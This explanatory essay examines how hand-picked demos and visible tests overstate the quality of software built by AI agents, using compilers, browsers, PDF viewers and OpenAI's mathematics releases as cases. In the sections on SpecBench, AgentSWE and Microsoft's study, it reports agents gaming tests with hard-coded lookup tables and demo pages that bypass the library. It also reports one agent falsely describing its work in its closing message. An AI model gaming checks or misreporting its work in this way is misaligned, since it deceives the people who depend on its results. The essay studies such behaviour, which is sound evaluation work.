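# Evaluating software built by AI agents: why hand-picked demos overstate what it can do, and how testing on real targets shows the gaps

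## What it means to say that AI agents built a program

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can write a file, run a command, read the result and act on it, and continue for thousands of steps. In 2026 companies and individual programmers have used agents to write whole programs so large that they would normally take a team of engineers months or years. Two well-known examples are a web browser from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, and a C compiler from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A compiler translates human-readable source code into instructions that a processor can run. Makers tend to present such programs through a few results, such as a web page that displays correctly, an operating system that starts, or a high score on a test suite. How much readers can conclude from these results depends on how the maker picked them, what the agents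 could see while they worked, and exactly what the maker is claiming.

### How agents write a large program

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini (2026) describes a script of a few lines that starts Claude with a file of written instructions and restarts it each time it finishes, in an endless loop. The instructions tell Claude to break the problem into small pieces, keep track of what it is working on and choose the next piece itself. Each session begins in a fresh working environment with no memory of earlier sessions, so the agents keep progress notes alongside the code. The script, the instructions, the tests and the way test results come back to the model make up what programmers call the *harness*.

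Many agents can share one code base, but they easily interfere with each other's work. Carlini ran sixteen at once. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same task, the version-control system forced the later one to pick another. A similar scheme worked less well at Cursor. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents held on to their claims for too long, and twenty of them got through about as much work as two or three. Under a later scheme without claims, agents avoided the hard tasks. Cursor then had planner agents write tasks, worker agents carry them out, and a judge agent decide at the end of each cycle whether to continue. The programmer Senko Rašić reports in *AI is building me a web browser* (2026) that parallel agents kept editing the same files and spent much of their time on the resulting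 conflicts, so he had Claude work on one feature at a time.

Under any of these arrangements, an agent needs a way to tell whether its last change helped, usually by running tests. Carlini spent most of his own effort on the tests. He writes that the check on the agents' work has to be "nearly perfect", because otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem.

People still decide a good deal even when they write none of the code. Carlini specified parts of the compiler's internal design, cut the agents off from the internet and let them use only the standard library of the programming language Rust. Rašić leaves every technical decision to Claude and has never looked at the code, which runs to about 400,000 lines for the browser alone. He gives Claude a list of web pages that he wants to work and some ground rules. Claude may not copy code from existing browsers or reuse a finished browser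 engine, but it may use general-purpose libraries, such as those for decoding images. Both projects count as "from scratch", though under somewhat different rules, so readers of any such announcement have reason to ask who provided the design, the tests and the ready-made parts.

### An example: the PDF viewer

Suppose a company announces a PDF viewer that AI agents wrote in one week. The announcement shows five documents open in the viewer, including a scientific article and a tax form, all sharp and complete. While writing the viewer, the agents could run 1,000 tests, each consisting of a small PDF file and a picture of how it should look. The finished viewer passes 990 of them.

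Each PDF file that someone might open in the viewer is a *target*. The *target population* is the set of all targets that the company's claim covers. If the claim is that the viewer opens PDF files found on the web, a usable list of that population already exists. Digital Corpora's *SAFEDOCS (CC-MAIN-2021-31-PDF-UNTRUNCATED)* holds 7.9 million different PDF files gathered from the public web in the summer of 2021. Its curators warn that it leaves out files behind logins and on private networks, and that it is a convenience sample, made up of whatever a web crawl happened to reach. It is also five years old. It would work well for testing a claim about PDF files on the public web, but less well for one about the files in a hospital or a law firm.

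The company's five documents are a *demo*, a set of results the maker chose in order to show the program working. If a journalist downloads the viewer and opens ten files from her own computer, she is doing a *spot check*, in which someone other than the maker tries a few targets the maker did not choose. Her check still doesn't measure how well the viewer handles the target population, because ten files from one person's computer may resemble each other more than they resemble files on the web.

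Testing the viewer also requires an *oracle*, a person or program that decides whether the viewer has drawn a page correctly. For thousands of files, a trusted program that does the same job as the one being tested is more practical than a person looking at the screen. Rašić's agent uses Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google's Chrome is based. It runs a test page in Chromium, records what happens and makes the new browser do the same. For the PDF viewer, the obvious oracle is an established viewer, but the choice matters because established viewers sometimes draw the same file differently. Menon and Woods (2023), in *Corpus-wide Analysis of Parser Behaviors via a Format Analysis Workbench*, ran two established programs, MuPDF and pdftoppm, on 10,000 real PDF files and compared the images. The images differed significantly for 422 files, mostly because fonts inside the files were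 labelled incorrectly. A new viewer that matched MuPDF exactly would therefore fail on about 4% of those 10,000 files if pdftoppm were the oracle.

The 1,000 tests in the example are *visible tests*, because the agents could run them while building. Agents cannot see *hidden tests* until the work is finished. In *ProgramBench*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026) use only hidden tests to grade agents, which must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that they can run but not read. The original program is the oracle. Yang and colleagues caution that any test suite checks a finite number of inputs, so it covers less than the program's full behaviour.

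A *pass rate* is the share of tests, or of targets, that succeed, and the two rates can differ widely. Rašić reports that all 2,745 elements on a BBC page sit within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. The check is demanding, but all 2,745 successes come from one target. Similarly, the viewer's 990 passes out of 1,000 are a pass rate on tests, and the company has not yet given a pass rate on PDF files from the web.

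### Four claims in one announcement

A reader of the company's announcement could come away believing any of the following:

- The viewer worked on at least one PDF file.
- It works on most PDF files from the web.
- It is as good as existing viewers in speed, size and safety.
- Agents can carry out projects of this kind in general.

One genuine success is enough to show that the viewer worked at least once. The best evidence is a program that a stranger can build and run on the same file with the same result. A screenshot is weaker evidence, but it is enough if nobody has doctored it. The five pictures don't show whether the other claims on the list are true.

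To find out whether the viewer works on most files, somebody has to draw files from the target population by a rule that ignores how well the viewer does on them, then count how many it handles correctly. Adding pictures to the announcement does not help, because the company could find fifty good ones as easily for a viewer that fails on most files as for one that rarely fails. One badly garbled document posted by a critic does not show much either, since a viewer that handles 95% of the web's PDF files still fails on hundreds of thousands of them. Rašić is careful to report both that he uses his browser for everyday reading and that it is "not great at complex JavaScript apps", meaning that it does well on the sort of page he put on his list and less well on another large part of the web.

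To compare a new program with an existing one, testers have to measure both on each quality separately. A PDF viewer may draw every page correctly but take a minute to do it. Carlini reports that the agents' compiler can build large, well-known programs, but that even with all its optimisations on, it produces less efficient code than GCC, the standard free compiler, does with all optimisations off. Safety is the hardest quality to establish. A PDF viewer opens files from strangers, some of whom design files to take over the reader's computer. A pass rate on ordinary files is almost no evidence of how the viewer handles these malicious files, so testers have to search deliberately for weaknesses.

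The claim about agents in general needs evidence from many projects, chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out, with the failures included. The PDF viewer is only one project, however many million files it opens. Yang and colleagues assembled 200 programs for this purpose, and *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) presents a similar benchmark built by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Announcements of single projects often make the general claim anyway. In one short post, Lin goes from a picture of Cursor's browser to the conclusion that hundreds of agents can work on one code base for weeks, "making real progress on ambitious projects". He mentions other projects, including a large migration of Cursor's own code and a much faster video renderer, but Cursor selected all of them. Carlini's approach is more informative in one respect, because he gave the same compiler task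 to successive Claude models. Opus 4.5's compiler passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, while Opus 4.6's could. That is decent evidence of progress from one model to the next on one task.

### Why browsers, compilers and emulators make good showcases

A browser impresses people partly because so few organisations have written one. Most browsers reuse the engine of Chrome, Safari or Firefox. But a browser is in some ways a convenient project for agents, because other people have already specified what it should do and written tests for it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note on Lin's post of the same title, Willison (2026) calls the existing test suites the "cheat code" for such a project. He also points out that Cursor's code base included copies of the official web standards, which the agents could consult.

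The main suite for browsers is the Web Platform Tests, which the makers of all the major engines share. Servo (2023), a browser engine project, reported that it had more than 52,000 tests containing nearly two million subtests. In October 2025 the independent browser Ladybird passed 90% of the subtests for the first time, with 1,964,649 passes (Ladybird, 2025). The number of passes had risen by about 111,000 in a month, mostly because the suite had gained about 101,000 subtests. Such a suite is close to ideal for an agent working in a loop because it breaks an enormous job into small pieces, each with a clear pass or fail.

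C compilers offer much the same: a written language standard, public test suites, and GCC to serve as an oracle. Emulators do too. They imitate the hardware of another machine, such as a games console, so that its software runs on a modern computer, and the console's own games are the targets. All three also produce results that anyone can appreciate at a glance. Carlini says his compiler can compile and run the 1993 game *Doom*, which he calls "the developer's ultimate litmus test".

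### Why real inputs are harder than the specification

A specification describes what inputs should look like, but real inputs often differ. In *2026: 2 of the Global Top 200 Websites Use Valid HTML*, Meiert (2026) ran the home pages of 200 of the world's most-visited websites through the official checker for HTML, the language of web pages. Two had no errors, and the median page had 27. A browser that handled only error-free pages would fail on nearly all of them, although web standards do specify how browsers should recover from many such errors.

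Ladybird shows that a browser can pass many tests and still fail on real websites. In January 2026, with 1,991,061 subtests passing, its developers made real websites their main priority. Ladybird (2026) reports that much of Gmail's interface did not respond properly to clicks, Instagram did not load until the developers added a missing feature, and TripAdvisor did not load until they corrected another. Many prominent sites also did not recognise the name Ladybird used to identify itself, and sent back a reduced page or an error. When the developers added the names of Chrome and Safari to the identification, modern versions of Google Search, Gmail and Instagram appeared at once. A conformance test could not have caught this problem, because it depends on how sites treat an unfamiliar browser.

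Emulators are difficult to build because games rely on quirks of the original hardware. According to mGBA (2014), the development blog of an emulator for Nintendo's Game Boy Advance, the average game for that console is "extremely buggy", and an emulator has to reproduce these quirks for the games to run. A game can also seem to run properly in an inaccurate emulator. mGBA (2017) describes *Pinball Fantasies*, a Game Boy title that does this but crashes within seconds in emulators built for accuracy.

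PDF files are messy too. *Looking for non-compliant documents using error messages from multiple parsers* (2020) notes that the format's specification is ambiguous in places. Companies have also added many of their own extensions. Many files break the rules slightly but still open because existing viewers tolerate the errors. People who have such files will expect a new viewer to open them too.

For C, researchers have measured how long the tail of unusual inputs is. Compiler writers often show what their compilers can do by building the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is written in GCC's own dialect of C, and its documentation's *Programming Language* describes many of that dialect's extensions as in use "as a matter of course". A compiler that followed only the C standard could not build it. Rigger, Marr and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding GCC Builtins to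 Develop Better Tools*, studied one group of extensions, the built-in functions that GCC adds to C, across 4,913 popular C projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They found at least one built-in in 37% of the projects. A compiler needs 32 built-ins to support half of the projects that use them, about 110 to support 90%, and about 1,600 to support 99%. Nobody seems to have measured this for PDF features, but if the pattern is similar, the agents could have had most of their work left when the company took its five screenshots.

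## How choosing what to show inflates a demo

The maker of the PDF viewer chose which project to announce, which attempt at it to keep, which version of the program to film and which files to open before anyone saw the five screenshots. Readers then chose which announcements to pass on. Each choice tends to favour good results, so the viewer looks better than it is, even if nobody is dishonest. Readers can't tell how much better unless they know how many options the maker had.

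### Where selection comes in

Suppose the company had its agents try to build twelve programs that week, including the PDF viewer, a spreadsheet and a video editor, and each had only a 10% chance of turning out well enough to show. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the company has a 72% chance of ending the week with something to announce. In general, if each of n independent tries succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The announcement could be accurate in every detail, but a customer who asked the same agents for a program of her own would probably be disappointed. To judge her chances, she would need to know how many projects the company started, including the ones it gave up on.

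Agents also produce different programs from the same instructions, because language models generate text partly at random and small early differences can lead to large ones. A maker can therefore run a project several times and keep the best result. This is a sensible way to get a good PDF viewer, as long as the maker counts the cost of every run. Carlini reports that his C compiler cost just under $20,000. If only one such run in ten produced a working compiler, the average cost of a working compiler would be closer to $200,000. He does not report whether Opus 4.6 attempted the compiler more than once.

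Even within a single run, the program changes from hour to hour. Carlini found that as the compiler neared the limit of what Opus 4.6 could do, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked before. In such a project, the PDF viewer might open the tax form but not the scientific article on Monday, and the article but not the form on Tuesday. Five screenshots taken over a week could then show five files that no single version opens. A demo can also rely on outside parts. Carlini made his demo video with GCC's assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, because he says the agents' own were still somewhat buggy. He lists this among the project's limitations, but people who watch a program run can't see which tools built it. They need a list of the outside parts, and one public version of the program that produced every result in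 the announcement.

The maker has the most freedom in choosing targets. Programmers use "demoware" for software that looks good in a demonstration and then fails in daily use. In *LLMs Are the Ultimate Demoware*, Meyer describes how he used to make it. He built a basic prototype, often a dashboard for managers, and then found a scenario in which it performed well. The managers saw the dashboard pick out one excellent salesperson and bought it. Their staff tried it on other data, got little out of it and stopped using it. Meyer's wider argument, that language models are no longer improving rapidly, has turned out to be wrong, but his account of how people prepare demos doesn't depend on it. For the PDF viewer, a reader would want to know how many files the company opened, where it got them, and whether it chose the five before or after seeing how they looked.

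Finally, readers mostly see the announcements that other people share. A screenshot in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) shows that one OpenAI post about new mathematical results had 15.2 million views within a day. A post about agents that had built a mediocre PDF viewer would not reach that many people. Suppose a hundred independent teams each try to build a viewer, and each has a 2% chance of a striking success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 87%, and that team is the one most people will hear about, even if every team reports its results in full.

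Selection can also make a program look worse than it is. If a viewer handles 90% of files, a critic who opens 20 files has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure to post. Readers have little control over what other people share, but they can look for studies that fixed their list of projects in advance, as ProgramBench did with its 200 programs.

### Five random files and five chosen ones

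How much a reader can learn from seeing a viewer open five PDF files depends on how the company chose them. A poor viewer might handle 30% of the PDF files on the web, and a good one 90%. If somebody draws five files at random, the poor viewer has about a 0.24% chance of opening all five (0.3^5), and the good viewer has about a 59% chance (0.9^5). Five successes are therefore 243 times as likely with the good viewer, a number statisticians call the *likelihood ratio*. A reader who started out thinking the company was equally likely to have either viewer should now be more than 99% sure that it has the good one.

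Now suppose the company tries 20 random files and shows five that opened. The poor viewer opens fewer than five about 24% of the time, so the company has enough files to show about 76% of the time. With the good viewer, it practically always does. The likelihood ratio is now only about 1.3, so a reader who started at even odds should put the chance of the good viewer at 57%, hardly more than before she saw the pictures.

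| Random files tried | Chance that at least five open, poor viewer (30%) | Chance that at least five open, good viewer (90%) | Likelihood ratio in favour of the good viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.24% | 59% | 243 |
| 10 | 15% | over 99.9% | 6.7 |
| 20 | 76% | over 99.9% | 1.3 |
| 50 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

The company's pictures lose most of their value as evidence of how often the viewer works once it has picked them from just ten files. Trying that many takes a few minutes, and the company can do it without deliberately searching for good results.

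The company could restore the lost information by reporting how many files it tried and how many opened. If five of the 20 opened, that result is about 20 billion times as likely with the poor viewer as with the good one. If 18 opened and the company showed its five favourites, the result is about 8 million times as likely with the good viewer, yet the five screenshots could be the same in both cases. When an announcement doesn't give these numbers, it is safest to assume that the maker tried enough files to find the successes it wanted.

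The calculation assumes that the 20 files are random. In practice, the company knows what its viewer does well and can choose short, simple documents, so it needs fewer tries. It could also pick five files at the start and have the agents work on the viewer until all five open. It could then truthfully report that it tried five files and showed every one, but the result would still reveal little about how the viewer handles other files.

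### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test language models use two measures that show the effect of repeated attempts. *Pass@k* counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* counts it as solved only if all k succeed. For independent attempts that each succeed with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. An agent that solves a task 70% of the time scores about 97% on pass@3 and 34% on pass^3. A demo is much like a pass@k result, except that its maker hasn't disclosed the number of attempts.

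Testers can't calculate pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) or pass^3 (the share solved all three times) from an average success rate, because real attempts are often not independent. Two agents could each succeed in half of their attempts and still score differently. An agent with an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt would score 87.5% on pass@3 and 12.5% on pass^3. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest would score 50% on both. Testers have to run each task several times to tell the two agents apart.

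Pass@k is the right measure when somebody can easily recognise a success. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can let a model try ten times and discard the nine attempts that fail. A company with very good tests can do the same with ten attempts at a PDF viewer. But the person who uses the viewer needs each of her files to open, and she may not notice if it leaves a line out of a contract. If she opens 20 files a week in a viewer that handles 90% of them, she has about a 12% chance of getting through the week without a failure.

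On programming tasks, the share that at least one model solves can be far higher than the share that every model solves. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports a three-way tie for first place on a benchmark that grades the quality of an agent's code as well as whether it works. Each model solved 33 of 95 tasks, or 35%, but not all the same ones. At least one model solved 55 tasks, so a maker who ran all three and showed the best result on each task could report a success rate of 58%. All three models solved only 13 tasks, or 14%, and those are the only ones where a customer would get a good result regardless of which model they picked.

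*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) measured how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions, written in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. All five scored 100% on a lenient measure that counted any success over repeated tries. On a strict measure, which required a model to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from questions that depend on seeing a picture correctly.

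The questions in this exam were also selected, in a way that makes models look worse. Kelly and colleagues began with errors that people had shared widely on social media. They wrote new questions and kept one only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. This procedure favours questions that models get right only some of the time. On easy questions in general, the best models are probably more consistent than 86%. Still, the exam clearly shows that a model can score about 97% on single tries while answering inconsistently in one family out of seven.

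The exam tests models on single questions and doesn't cover agents that use tools. An agent writing a PDF viewer also makes mistakes, and it can fix the ones its tests catch. The rest stay in the program, unnoticed until a user opens a file that triggers them.

### OpenAI's mathematics results, with and without the number of attempts

For most announcements of AI achievements, nobody outside the company knows how many attempts the successes came from. In mathematics, OpenAI went from omitting this number to reporting it within about two months.

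At the start of August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results by an unreleased model on ten open problems. The company said that the computing cost of finding the solutions was roughly $2,000 but, as Willison (2026) pointed out, it did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the team had tried about 500 problems, which would mean a success rate of 2%. The rumour could be badly wrong, but OpenAI had given readers no better information, and the ten results would look the same whether the team had tried 15 problems or 500.

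Mathematicians pressed for more openness after OpenAI announced that it had many results but gave no details. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations from the independent advisory group AGMAI, draws on more than 600 replies to a survey about that announcement. OpenAI says it used the recommendations in preparing its next release, on October 6. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), that release covered 372 problems, and the company withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts for errors within a day. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it also promised "statistics about the number of attempted problems".

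*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. It produced results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. Of those 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% were solutions of special cases.

Counting the failed attempts, a mathematician who has one similar problem can expect to get nothing about ten times out of eleven. Someone who saw only the 722 manuscripts might have supposed that the model could solve most problems mathematicians gave it. Leaving out the failures also makes each success seem to need less computing. OpenAI says an average result used about as much computing as three hours of "ChatGPT Pro thinking", the company's most intensive consumer service. If the failed attempts took as long as the successful ones, the total comes to about 32 hours per success.

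The rate is still "insanely impressive", as Leech and colleagues put it, because human mathematicians had left these problems open. The model's failures on other problems do not weaken its proofs, and 42% of the problems came with complete proofs that a computer can check. By contrast, a PDF viewer's value to a user depends on the share of her files that it opens. The figure of 4,000 therefore matters a great deal for judging what the model can do with the next problem, though it has little bearing on theorems the model has already proved.

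Readers also need to know how many attempts the model had at each problem. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, which leaves little room for keeping the best of many runs. However, Leech and colleagues note that the most striking result in the release, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure, and they suspect it took far more computing than the others. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the proofs.

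The day after the release, Marcus complained, "We know nothing about the failure rate." The 4,000 figure largely resolves that complaint, but a failure rate depends on the problems as well as the model. Leech and colleagues mention that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%. The drop to 9% may reflect harder problems on a longer list rather than a worse model. A company that chooses its own list can raise or lower its success rate without changing the model.

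One remedy is for someone else to choose the problems in advance. In February 2026 OpenAI tried the ten problems of First Proof, a set compiled by others, and published all ten attempts. It judged that at least five had a high chance of being correct, and withdrew its earlier view that a sixth was probably correct. Ten problems are too few for a precise success rate, but OpenAI left no failures out.

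Epoch AI maintains larger lists. According to its *About FrontierMath*, its collection of open problems can serve as "something of a 'denominator'" for what AI contributes to mathematics, because otherwise it is hard to tell how common impressive results are. Another list has 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026. Epoch AI warns that these 68 are not a sample of mathematics as a whole, so a success rate on them applies to the kind of problems that interested Erdős. The makers of browsers and compilers could easily publish their own denominator by counting the projects their agents started.

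### When one success is enough

A hand-picked demo can still prove that something is possible, because one genuine success is enough, whether it came on the first run or the thousandth. For example, a single agent-written compiler that builds the Linux kernel shows that agents can write one.

Carlini says he built his compiler to test what language models "can just barely achieve today", so that people can prepare for what later models will do reliably. A hard project that might well fail suits that purpose better than a typical one. When an ability first appears, agents succeed so rarely that their average over many projects would be close to zero, and anyone who watched only the average would notice the change late. Carlini could notice it early because he gave successive Claude models the same hard task.

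The best result also matters when the person using the agents can tolerate failures. An attacker can ask agents a hundred times to write a program for breaking into computers, then use the one version that works. Defenders should therefore care about pass@100, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds, even if the agents' average performance is poor.

Makers and readers go wrong when they take a result of this kind as a measure of reliability. Carlini guards against this by stating that the compiler builds many projects but not all, and that it isn't yet a drop-in replacement for an established compiler. He also published the source code and invited readers to try it on their favourite C projects, so anyone can test how often the compiler works on targets they choose themselves.

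## Why agents' programs do best on the tests they were built against

A maker who reports every attempt and result can still overstate how well a program works. The company's PDF viewer passes 990 of its 1,000 visible tests, but the agents had a week to make it pass those exact tests, so the score partly reflects which problems they knew about. Whenever a test failed, an agent changed the code until it passed, and nobody checked whether the change also helped with other PDF files.

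### How repairs wear out a test

Suppose the company had started with 2,000 test files, given a random half to the agents and kept the other half hidden. The first working version of the viewer fails about 400 tests in each half, so either half gives a fair estimate of its pass rate on the whole collection, which is 60%. The agents then repair 390 of the 400 failures they can see. Some repairs are general. For example, adding a common compression method that the viewer lacked fixes every file that uses it, in both halves. Other repairs help only the file that failed. If half of the repairs carry over, about 195 of the hidden failures disappear too, and the viewer ends up passing 99% of the visible tests and about 80% of the hidden ones. The visible tests stopped being a fair sample of the collection once the agents started repairing the failures in them.

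The same thing happens with real bug fixes. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, write both a fix and a test for each of 449 bug reports from Python projects. The fix passed the model's test at the first try in 229 cases, and 179 of those fixes (78%) also passed hidden tests from the projects' developers. For the other 220, the model reworked the code, or occasionally the test, until the two agreed or it ran out of tries. Another 22 fixes then passed the model's test, but only 8 of them (36%) passed the hidden tests. Some of the drop is probably because these bugs were harder, since the first fix for each had failed. Still, a pass after repeated repairs was clearly weaker evidence than a pass at the first try. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) states that a test used to revise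 a program can no longer serve as unseen validation of it.

### General code, narrow code and a missing product

When the viewer passes a test, any of the following may have happened:

- The agents wrote general code, and the test file is one of many that it handles.
- The agents wrote narrow code, which handles the test file and perhaps a few very similar ones.
- The agents satisfied the test without making the product. Suppose the company had asked for a PDF component that other programmers could put into their own software, and the tests looked at a demo window. The agents could write all the drawing code in the demo window and leave the component empty.

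Narrow code is often an honest mistake. In one bug report that Ahmed and colleagues used, Django, a toolkit for building websites, displayed a certain kind of stored data with the wrong quotation marks. The generated test checked the one example in the report. The repaired code displayed that example correctly, but for data it could not convert, it showed the mark for an empty field instead of the text the hidden test required.

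Hidden tests can usually distinguish general code from code that works only on the tests it was built against. They may not reveal that an agent has built a demo instead of a full product, because a demo window that can display PDFs in general will display the hidden ones too.

### SpecBench: features that work only one at a time

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference between scores on visible and hidden tests for 30 programs that agents had to write themselves. In the researchers' own versions, the programs range from a parser for the JSON data format, at about 1,500 lines, to an operating system kernel, at about 110,000. The agents received a written specification and visible tests that mostly check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as real users would. For a database, visible tests check separately that it can join two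 tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test may require all three in one query. The specification includes a warning to expect such combinations, and the researchers' own versions pass both sets of tests.

Agents got almost full marks on the visible tests whichever model they used. Scores on the hidden tests were much lower and varied more. Runs with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, scored about 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. Larger programs tended to do worse. The biggest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000. Size is only a rough guide, though, because some large programs divide neatly into separate parts.

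The most extreme case was a C compiler. OpenAI's agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through GCC, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that recognises each test and reproduces its stored result. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The harness kept whichever version scored best on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

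Such tricks were rare. More often, agents wrote reasonable code for each feature but no common structure to connect the features. The visible tests never required the features to work together, so the agents saw no failures to fix. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows could not find columns from a second table.

The gap between the visible and hidden scores reflects both fitting to the visible tests and the extra difficulty of the hidden ones. Combining features is harder than handling them singly, so a programmer who had never seen the visible tests might also do worse on the hidden set. Zhao and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the difference a "reward hacking gap" and treat anything above zero as a sign that the agent has gamed the tests. Some of the test sets are also small, with 15 visible and 11 hidden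 tests for the database, and the main models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2-Codex, date from early 2026 or before. For someone deciding whether to use the database, however, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. She would have learned almost nothing about how it handles queries that use several features from a score of 100% on the visible tests.

### AgentSWE: two good examples and six bad ones

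In *SpecBench*, the agents had dozens of visible tests for most programs. Customers who order a program often supply just a description and an example or two. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) imitated such an order. The software to build was itself an agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs or answers questions about a database. The building agent started from scratch in ten tasks and added features to an existing product in ten others. It had the full written requirement and two visible cases, and could submit its work several times for a score and comments on those cases. The researchers then froze the program and ran it on six hidden cases. A language model graded each result from 0 to 100 against a checklist based on the requirement. Programs that crashed, ran out of time or delivered nothing usable got zero.

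Of the 50 attempts to create an agent from scratch, 11 finished with at least 90 points on the visible cases. Those 11 averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. One of them was a 2,073-line database tool written by the model Qwen3.6. It recognised the two visible requests by phrases they contained and ran queries written for them in advance. Over ten rounds its visible score rose from 38 to as high as 99. On five of the six hidden cases, it stopped within a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type". It failed the sixth because it looked for a table that did not exist.

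Most of the low hidden scores have more ordinary causes. Wang and colleagues chose hidden cases to cover parts of the requirement that the visible cases leave out, so the hidden cases were harder by design. In 58% of the hidden runs they traced, the program crashed, timed out or otherwise produced nothing they could grade. Many of these programs were simply fragile, which is a different fault from narrow code. Fragility matters just as much to a customer, but more varied tests would not necessarily fix it.

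The remaining five tasks isolate fitting better because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool, so neither set was harder by design. In these tasks, the agents had to raise an existing agent's score on a public benchmark. Over 25 runs, the versions that the harness selected improved by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones. In 14 of the runs, Wang and colleagues found code made for the kinds of task that appeared among the visible cases. Luck also contributed, because the harness picked the best of up to five versions on as few as ten cases. A version could win by luck on those cases and then do no better than the others on new ones.

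The study did not include newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, which might do better, and its scores depend on a language model's judgement. Even so, it is not safe to infer a program's quality from two cases that its builder practised on.

### Microsoft's experiment: full marks without the library

In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a task where it was possible to pass every test without delivering what the instructions asked for. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. Users can sort the table, select rows, resize columns and navigate by keyboard. The original has about 5,800 lines of code and works with React, a framework for building web interfaces, but the agents' version had to work with Angular, a competing framework. The agents could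 read and run the original to resolve any doubt about how the table should behave.

The agents had to deliver a *library*, a set of components that other programmers can use in their own pages. The instructions required "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos". The score came from 222 tests that operated a table in a real browser, for example by clicking a column heading and checking the order of the rows. The original table passes all 222. Because a component does nothing visible until a page uses it, the tests ran on a demo page.

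Ma and colleagues compared three conditions:

- **No access:** the agents checked their own work however they liked, and the researchers ran the 222 tests afterwards.
- **Access with a warning:** the agents could run the tests whenever they wanted, but the instructions told them to use the tests as an aid and "not as the goal".
- **Access without the warning:** the instructions told the agents to finish once the tests passed and they had covered what the task required.

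Agents with access saw each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. The agents were two versions of GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times in each condition, for 18 runs in total.

After the runs, the researchers checked whether the demo page used the library's code for four parts of each table: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column of the results table gives the number of parts for which it did not, either because the demo page had its own copy of the code or because the library had no such code.

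| Model | Access to the tests | Tests passed in each run (of 222) | Parts the library did not supply in each run (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | With a warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Without the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | With a warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
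| GPT-5.5 | Without the warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without access to the tests, the agents wrote real but incomplete libraries that failed between 33 and 74 tests. With access, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The twelfth scored 161, and in that run the agent never ran the tests. But in seven of the 12 runs, at least one part of the working table was missing from the library or did not come from it. The researchers examined 48 parts in these runs and found that the demo page had its own copy of 12 and that 8 were missing from the library entirely. In one run, GPT-5.5 put everything in a single 1,758-line file and made no library, but in its closing message it still listed "standalone table primitives" among the things it had implemented.

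#### Switching off the library

To confirm what they had found by reading the code, Ma and colleagues disabled parts of the libraries. For each part, they replaced the function that implemented it with one that does nothing, left everything else unchanged, and reran the part's tests.

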